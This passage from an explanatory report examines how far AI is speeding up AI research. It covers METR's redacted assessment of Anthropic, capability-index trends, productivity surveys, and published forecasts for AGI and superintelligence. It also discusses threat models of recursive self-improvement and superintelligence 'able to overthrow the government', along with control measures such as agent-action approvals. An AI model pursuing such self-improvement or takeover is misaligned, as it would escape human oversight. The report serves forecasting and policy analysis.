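Capability is measured on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The value of 1 for r comes from assuming that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. The 6.5 means that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index.

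The unknown quantity must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. At that value, a one-point improvement in a model raises research effort by 15%. If r is 1, software eventually becomes about 15% more efficient, which is enough to improve the model by roughly another point.

One estimate of the actual increase comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said it made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Each point would then lead to only about 0.6 of another, so the effect would fade.

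Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. But the 9% gain per point is an average over more than a year. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The authors expect the return to keep rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

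The result is also sensitive to r. With a gain of 9% per point, the condition would hold if r were above about 1.8, which is within the range of 0.4 to 3.6 that Forethought considers. The authors list one estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold gain would fall to about 7% per point. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would mean a lower r for the same progress. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

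In a July note for METR (2026), two of the authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and as a first draft they hope to improve. The September 15 version predates METR's November report on Anthropic, and it is unclear whether they have revised the calculation since. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as before does not by itself contradict them, because AI can double the pace of research even if the pace would stop rising once the company stopped adding staff and chips.

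The interval can also be short without self-sustaining feedback. Companies are still adding chips, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more. Weak feedback would lengthen the interval most if growth in compute slowed, either because power or capital was limited or because people decided to slow it.

### Deliberate limits

Most forecasts of rapid progress, including those of the AI Futures Project and Kwa, leave out the possibility that people will decide to slow down. In an essay on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed with it (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic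 using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR's study of Anthropic found fast progress, but it ended less than seven weeks after the essay, too soon to show much about whether the companies will act on the call.

A pause affects the interval only if it comes after a human-level language model and before general AI, because an earlier pause delays both dates equally. A one-year pause between the two would lengthen a 1.4-year interval to 2.4 years, a much larger proportional change than it would make to a ten-year interval. Developers might make up some of the lost time afterward, because companies could keep buying chips and researchers could keep having ideas during the pause.

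Security rules could slow research. A company might require people to approve what its agents do, or keep its most capable models off the internet. If approvals added 10 days to the 100-day project described earlier, the project would take 10% longer without AI. With AI, it would take 38 days instead of 28, which is 36% longer, and the speed-up over the original 100 days would fall from 3.6 to 2.6.

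Governments could also limit the compute that companies use for research. Tadepalli argues that his result favors such rules, because AI labor is less effective without compute. In his model, ten times the labor makes progress 3.5 times as fast if compute stays fixed, and ten times as fast if compute also grows tenfold. The more AI research depends on compute, the more effective such a limit would be.

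Local opposition to data centers can limit compute, even when it comes from people who have no view on AGI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. They think political barriers could stop an acceleration that is technically possible. A company can build elsewhere, but finding another site and connecting it to the power grid takes time that AI researchers cannot easily shorten.

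## What has been measured when models do machine learning research

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small team from METR studied Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about broader work.

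thezvi quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used for different kinds of training, past gains in efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, and two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring the acceleration helped with the analysis. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out. In a few cases Anthropic also withheld data that it considered too sensitive.

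Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that some of them depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster too.

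The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment on the most important points. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Seeing all the evidence might not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and METR's own staff disagreed about it.

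### The capability index

The main evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish is a capability index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

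where a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. This makes it possible to compare an old model that took only easy tests with a new one that took only hard tests, as long as enough models in between took both.

METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before. Anthropic therefore made almost two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year, if a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down.

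The estimate depends on how one analyzes the data. Lorica reports that different treatments of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which METR lists among the ways it might have overestimated the acceleration. Some of the acceleration would then be Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

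A faster trend is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend, while Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. Someone looking only at released models could reasonably conclude that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

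METR's case against a one-time jump as the sole explanation depends on unreleased models, whose scores are too high for a jump alone to explain. The Indian Express lists three, known as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs finished between July and October. But dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. He suspects that two of the new data points come from the same underlying models as public releases, so they may add less evidence than separate models would. The difference between 1.63 and 1.9 times the earlier slope matters for forecasting because a one-time jump will not repeat every year.

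AI progress can also accelerate without AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. METR's baseline period begins at almost the same time. If Anthropic followed the industry trend, the new acceleration comes on top of the earlier one, but if it was late to benefit from reasoning models, some of the new acceleration may have the same cause as the earlier one.

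According to Infobae, METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement, because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

### From twice the pace to a speed-up of 1.7

A doubling in the pace of progress does not imply a research speed-up of 2, because AI may not have caused all of the increase. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and thinks other factors were more important in late 2025. Anthropic removed its reasons from the public report.

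Lifland and colleagues put the resulting research speed-up at 1.7. One can get this figure by splitting the acceleration into factors that multiply together. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15. A simpler method, taking 80% of the extra pace, gives 1.8.

The result depends on both of METR's uncertain numbers.

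| Overall acceleration | Speed-up if AI accounts for 80% | Speed-up if AI accounts for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

With an overall acceleration of 2, Tadepalli's estimate that AI caused less than half of it implies a speed-up below 1.4.

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and risks, also includes a figure of 1.7 for the whole acceleration, whatever its cause. If AI accounted for 80% of that acceleration, the research speed-up would be only about 1.5.

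### Why Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate, meaning that better models no longer scored much higher.

The private version of the report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

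METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. thezvi gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5. The main change by November was in the data, to which METR added the newest unreleased models, raising the estimate from the Haiku card's 1.7 to 1.9. Including these models also made it harder to dismiss the faster progress as a single jump, which bears on whether a doubling is sustained.

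The September finding and METR's report partly concern different questions. METR's central estimate is that progress has doubled and that AI caused most, but not all, of the increase. If AI alone must double the pace, a speed-up of 1.7 is not enough.

Anthropic's safety policy may not require that much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes two conditions for the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met both. In a filing for its planned stock offering, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish has promised a separate report with Anthropic's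 own analysis.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

As Cotra explains, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive.

First, researchers improve only the software, while much of the progress comes from larger training runs. If software and compute each contributed half of the earlier progress, and compute keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress. If software contributed two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

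In the second step, Cotra assumes that labor and compute for experiments are equally important, so the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If compute stays the same, labor must become 4 times as productive to double that pace, and 9 times as productive to triple it.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so labor has to keep growing faster than before to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that a tenfold productivity gain would be needed today. She compares this to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating and people often have to wait for each other's work.

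Anthropic's employees report gains of about this size. In informal polls on Slack, those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

The agreement gives some support to Cotra's estimate, but both numbers are uncertain. If experiments were twice as important as labor, doubling or tripling software progress would require labor to become 8 to 27 times as productive, even before allowing for harder problems. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

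METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for similar reasons. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic used the survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence. So its doubts about surveys apply whether the results suggest AI is doing a lot of the research or only a little.

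"Four times as productive" can mean several things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, proposes a strict definition: Anthropic would value its present AI assistance the same as having no AI but a technical staff who could work four hours for every hour that passed. Those hours include thinking and meetings as well as coding. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, but Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely under this definition. Employees who answer a quick poll may be thinking only of the tasks for which the model is most useful.

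### From code to capability

The amount of code people write, the number of tasks they finish, the research speed-up and the progress in capability are separate quantities. A large increase in one may have little effect on the next.

Suppose that researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI lets them write it eight times as fast. A task that took 100 hours now takes 65, of which 5 are for coding, so they finish 1.54 times as many tasks. If labor and compute for experiments are equally important, software progress becomes √1.54, or 1.24, times as fast. And if software contributes half of all progress in capability, overall AI progress becomes only 12% faster.

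The gains can also disappear if programmers write code that nobody needs, or finish small tasks while a project waits for a training run. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* points out that if a company removes its tightest bottleneck, its speed depends on the next one. Most employees could therefore work more than four times as fast without the company getting much faster.

The calculation assumes AI helps only with coding, but AI can also help with several steps at once. It might choose better experiments, reduce the compute each one needs and write the code for it. An eightfold increase in code is not enough to tell whether research is going 12% faster or twice as fast.

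Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that the eightfold increase in the code its staff merge each day is "almost certainly" more than the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. The company does not reward staff for writing more code, which removes one reason to inflate the total. But code takes little effort to produce with AI, so people may write programs they would previously have done without.

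### Anthropic's other measures

Two of Anthropic's measures come closer to measuring finished tasks. On its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* notes that these results are self-reported and unaudited.

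The 52-fold result is good evidence that models have become much better at speeding up code when there is a clear measure of success that they can check after each attempt. This is a useful but limited part of research. The result does not mean that Anthropic can train a new model for 1/52 of the cost, because the possible speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, and engineers have usually already optimized the code for a company's largest runs.

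In September, Anthropic published an estimate of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude still does this work under human supervision, so the figure is not the share that would continue without the researchers. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and these might overlook mistakes that Claude models tend to make or misjudge how much a person contributed outside the written record.

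The share of work Claude does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, each project would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. To reach Cotra's tenfold gain, people would have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement to METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon become more important. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

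### OpenAI's research intern and its "High" rating

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose what to study. The goal is defined by the tasks the system can do, so OpenAI could meet it without its research as a whole going any faster.

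The claim is also about what the system can do, which may differ from what it does reliably. In OpenAI's own data on shorter tasks, of four to eight hours, people had to intervene in more than half of those its agents completed successfully. An intern who needs occasional help can still be valuable, but the time researchers spend helping reduces the gain.

In a system card from November 2026, OpenAI gave a model its first "High" rating for AI self-improvement. The 2025 version of its safety framework defines "High" as an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The rating describes help for researchers, which is far less than full automation. The square-root formula implies that this help could increase progress much less than it increases labor. OpenAI rates its own models, and outsiders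 can't easily judge whether a system helps as much as a good engineer would.

### Tests by outside researchers

The strongest reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them is a randomized trial that METR published in 2025. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers did in open-source projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use it.

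The models were from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers now. But it shows that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, even after they have finished the work. Developers who watch a model produce code may not notice how long they spend writing instructions, waiting and correcting its mistakes. Anthropic's staff could be making a smaller error of the same kind and still be gaining a great deal from AI.

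*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports that METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many developers would no longer work without AI. If those who refuse are the ones who gain most, the remaining comparisons will make AI look less useful than it is. Time has also become harder to measure because developers now work differently with AI. For example, someone who runs several agents at once may take longer over each task but finish more in a day. METR thinks productivity has improved, but says it can no longer measure the gain reliably with this design.

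Even a successful repeat of the trial would leave out much of what matters for AI research, because the trial measured individuals completing tasks in open-source projects. At an AI company, people share code and computers, and a faster programmer may just wait longer for a review or for an experiment to finish.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested a larger part of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

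Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and the original authors may have favored their own approach. Newer models might also do better. Still, the result illustrates how a large gain in coding can fail to produce research. Finishing the engineering quickly saves little time if a researcher has to discard the findings and start again.

It is also consistent with METR's finding that models designed no useful AI evaluations. TasteVal, a test of research judgment, has eight tasks and a comparison group of 24 experts. Eight tasks can cover only a few of the decisions a researcher makes in a year. Some of the most important decisions, such as whether to abandon a project that has shown no results, may take months to prove right or wrong.

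## Published dates for AGI and estimates of the interval

Published median dates for AGI range from about the end of 2027 to 2116. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the question is worded. Some of the most widely quoted dates are also not for AGI but for something else, such as AI that can do AI research by itself, or superintelligence.

### Surveys and forecasting sites

In 2023, AI Impacts ran its largest survey of machine learning researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Some respondents were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Others were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and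 their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The median date for occupations should therefore be no later than the median for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Slow adoption shouldn't explain this, because the survey asked when the machines would be feasible, not when employers would use them. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of a surgeon or a plumber, and "task" of something on a screen. Whatever the cause, few respondents can have had a settled date in mind, and neither median is reliable to within a decade or two.

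The medians also move a lot between surveys. AI Impacts' median for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two. The 2023 respondents answered before companies released reasoning models, and they might well give earlier dates now.

A more recent survey, from the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026, gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with unusually good records on many kinds of forecasting questions). Both dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' date is later than the one AI researchers gave for all tasks in 2023, which is odd because the institute's definition leaves out physical work. Unless the definition's requirement to outperform strong professionals explains most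 of the difference, the institute's panel is more skeptical than the researchers were.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect much earlier dates. On July 26, 2026, the median was August 23, 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for "general AI" (about 1,900). Neither question requires AI to do a job. The forecasters are also volunteers, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to answer questions about AI.

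### Revisions in October and November 2026

In the fall of 2026, several well-known people moved their dates earlier, but they were not all forecasting the same event. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several events that people may have in mind, including the first system with a given ability, the first large effect on the physical world, and the point when people no longer take part in AI research. These events could be years apart.

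In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI system could train a more powerful successor with no human involved at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. In October he wrote that he now thought full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027, having previously thought 2028 more likely (NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026)). This could mean that he now considers 2027 the most likely single year, or that he gives it a better than even chance. The first would be a small change, because if "by 2027" in May meant by the end of that year, he was already giving 2028 alone about the same 30% as the whole period before it.

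Clark based the revision on recent results in mathematics that seemed creative and on TasteVal, the test of research judgment. According to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), a model taking the test receives a problem in AI development and proposes experiments. A coding agent that is the same for every model runs them, and the model interprets the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human reference result with less computing and was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. By this measure, the leading models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

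TasteVal did not find the same acceleration in the quality of the final results, for which it estimated a doubling time of 14.6 months. Efficiency matters if a shortage of compute for experiments limits research, because a model that needs fewer experiments can get more from the same computers. But greater efficiency doesn't show that models are reaching results that people couldn't. The models also did not choose the problem, train a new model or decide how to change themselves, all of which Clark's milestone requires.

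Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, now sees a reasonable chance that within a year companies will produce AI much better than people at almost everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes a summary by Patel, the podcast's host, that gives Christiano's view as a 1 in 3 chance that, if nobody slows development, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If the chance stayed at 1 in 3 every year, the median date would be about 20 months away, in mid-2028, but Christiano might expect the chance to rise or fall.

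Christiano's earlier odds were much lower. The notes to *Paul Christiano - Preventing an AI Takeover*, an interview Patel recorded when Christiano headed the Alignment Research Center, give odds of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 for an unnamed milestone. The size of the revision is therefore uncertain, but a one-third chance within one year is far higher than 15% by 2030 for any similar event.

In October, Patel told the economist Tyler Cowen that systems matching people "across all cognitive domains" were a couple of years away, according to Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes a later essay in which he predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. The two forecasts are compatible, because matching people in general is easier than matching the best expert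 in each field. Patel also told Cowen that someone at Anthropic expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months. The person would not say why, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the forecast is sound.

In its November update, the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is the boldest forecast by a group. Mowshowitz puts the chance of this slightly below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, so his median is probably in 2028. He warns that some people are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

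Most of these revisions followed METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic, so they are not independent of one another. Mowshowitz complains that the report should not have surprised anyone who had listened to what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their progress. If he is right, the cluster of new dates is partly a late response to old information.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among the people who worry most about AI, the majority still think the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She was describing the result of a simple extrapolation, which is a weaker claim than a forecast.

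### Longer dates and unchanged views

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to transform the economy over decades. He told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that many bottlenecks lie between gains in AI's abilities and their effects on the world. His forecast is about those effects, so he could accept an early date for AGI and still expect slow change. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), he said his view holds unless there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. Even then, he does not think any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

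In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts separately when AI will be able to do most knowledge work and when it will actually do it. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is already clever enough in a sense, and that its main weaknesses are confusion, false statements, poor awareness of its situation and difficulty acting independently. If AI improves on these as fast as on METR's time horizons, AGI would come toward the early end of his range. His later dates allow for a shortage of compute from about 2028, or for a lack of memory that written notes can't make up for. He gives a 25% chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within three years after AGI, and a 50% chance within ten.

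In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought AI agents would take a decade to actually work. In August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought AI might fully automate AI research by 2030 or 2031 and reach superintelligence by 2032 or 2033, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, who helped develop the Direct Approach, expected AGI in 2045 or later.

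Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in early 2026 that "a country of geniuses in a data center" was a few years away (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, reports that Amodei gave it a 90% chance within ten years and thought it might happen in 2026. Almost anyone with a median before 2030 could accept the 90% figure, so it is weak evidence of his median.

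### The dates side by side

The table runs roughly from the earliest date to the latest. Where a forecaster has not given a median, it shows the nearest equivalent.

| Forecaster | What the date refers to | Forecast made | Median or nearest equivalent | Range or other odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
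| Clark | AI that can build its successor without people | October 2026 | 2027 | In May: 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Probably 2028 | Just under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | November 2026 | No median | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 | In October 2025: quartiles of April 2026 and May 2031 |
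| Amodei | "A country of geniuses in a data center" | Early 2026 | Within a few years | 90% within ten years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best expert in every field | November 2026 | By 2030 | None |
| Greenblatt | Superintelligence | August 2026 | 2032 or 2033 | None |
| Metaculus | General AI, including assembly of a model car | July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Undated | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
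| Karpathy | AI agents that actually work | October 2025 | About 2035 | None |
| Besiroglu | AGI | 2025 | 2045 or later | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI in non-physical work | April–May 2026 | 2047, conditional | None |
| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2023 | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI in non-physical work | April–May 2026 | 2050, conditional | Quartiles of 2039 and 2065 |
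| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2023 | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |

Differing definitions can't explain the whole spread in forecasts. Greenblatt expects superintelligence about 15 years before the superforecasters' median for AGI, although superintelligence is the harder milestone. People also disagree about what will happen once AI does most AI research, and about how much to trust evidence from inside AI companies.

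Conditions account for some of the difference too, since Lifland and colleagues, Mowshowitz and Christiano all assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Several of the people who forecast early dates work for AI companies or help govern them. They may know about unreleased models, but the companies also benefit when investors and governments believe that powerful AI is close. In Willison (2025), *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*, the programmer Simon Willison says he tends to ignore such forecasts from companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but takes Clark more seriously because of his long-running newsletter.

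### Estimates of the interval

On Metaculus, the July 2026 medians for weakly general AI and general AI are about 50 months apart. This gap is the site's closest match to the interval between a human-level language model and AGI, because the weakly general AI question is mostly about language and mathematics. But it is the difference between two medians, and may not be the interval that any forecaster expects.

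Suppose human-level language models arrive after 1, 3 or 5 years, and AGI arrives after 6, 7 or 12 years, with each date equally likely. The medians are 3 and 7 years, a difference of 4 years, but the median interval depends on which date for the models is paired with which date for AGI.

| First milestone | AGI, if an early first milestone means early AGI | Interval | AGI, if an early first milestone means a long wait | Interval |
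|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 years | 5 years | 12 years | 11 years |
| 3 years | 7 years | 4 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 5 years | 12 years | 7 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| **Median: 3 years** | **7 years** | **5 years** | **7 years** | **3 years** |

Each milestone's dates have the same probabilities in both cases, but the median interval is 5 years in one and 3 years in the other. The median interval therefore cannot be calculated from a separate forecast for each milestone, even if both forecasts are complete. The mean interval can, because it equals the difference between the mean dates, and it is 5⅓ years in both cases.

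Either pattern could be realistic. In Davidson's simulations, if AGI is easy to build, it tends to arrive early and soon after the first milestone, which resembles the first case. The second case is more likely if AGI depends on something that progresses on its own schedule, such as robotics, because a later language model would then leave a shorter wait for robotics.

It is better to ask about the interval directly. On Metaculus, casens (2021) asked for the time from weakly general AI to the first superintelligence in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. In October 2025, the median of 332 forecasts was 32.6 months. The forecasts varied widely; in July 2025, when the median was 29.9 months, the quartiles were about 8 and 120 months.

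Fitting a bell curve to the logarithm of the interval, using those quartiles, gives roughly a one-in-three chance that superintelligence follows within a year. The forecasters also gave a 12.1% chance that it would take more than 50 years (600 months). Those intervals alone add at least 73 months to the mean, making it more than twice the median. The lower quartile of 8 months is more useful than the mean or the median for planning how much time there would be to prepare.

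A separate Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), concerns a superintelligent oracle, which answers questions but does not act in the world. The median forecast rose from 19.1 months in March 2025 to 22.4 in October, and the upper quartile rose from 98 to 159. The shorter median makes sense because answering questions is only part of what a superintelligence could do.

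### Why superintelligence seems to come before general AI

These figures appear to conflict. Adding 32.6 months to August 2028 gives superintelligence in the spring of 2031, about a year and a half before the median date for general AI. But a superintelligence should be able to do everything the general AI question requires, so it should not arrive before general AI.

One likely reason is that different people answered. The superintelligence question had 332 forecasters, while the general AI question has about 1,900, and people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to forecast superintelligence. Many of the answers may also be old, because the superintelligence question gained only 12 forecasters between July and October 2025. The published interval is also from nine months before the July 2026 dates. At that time, the median date for weakly general AI was September 2027, and adding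 32.6 months gives the middle of 2030.

The general AI question also requires a robot to assemble a model car. Superintelligent software might exist before anyone had connected it to a capable enough robot and demonstrated this. That would resolve the conflict only if forecasters think of superintelligence as mainly intellectual. If they expect it to surpass people at physical work too, it should be able to assemble the car.

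Finally, adding a median interval to a median date has the same problem as subtracting one median date from another, because early starts may tend to be followed by short or long intervals. Metaculus could measure how much each explanation matters by asking the same people for all three dates at the same time.

Other estimates of the interval begin and end at different milestones.

| From | To | Estimate |
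|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | General AI | About 50 months, by subtracting Metaculus medians |
| Weakly general AI | Superintelligent oracle | 22.4 months, with quartiles of 5 and 159 |
| Weakly general AI | Superintelligence | 32.6 months |
| AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI able to do all of them | 3 years (Davidson) |
| Automated coder | Superintelligence | 60% chance of under three years (Lifland) |
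| Full automation of AI research | Superintelligence | About 2 years (Greenblatt) |

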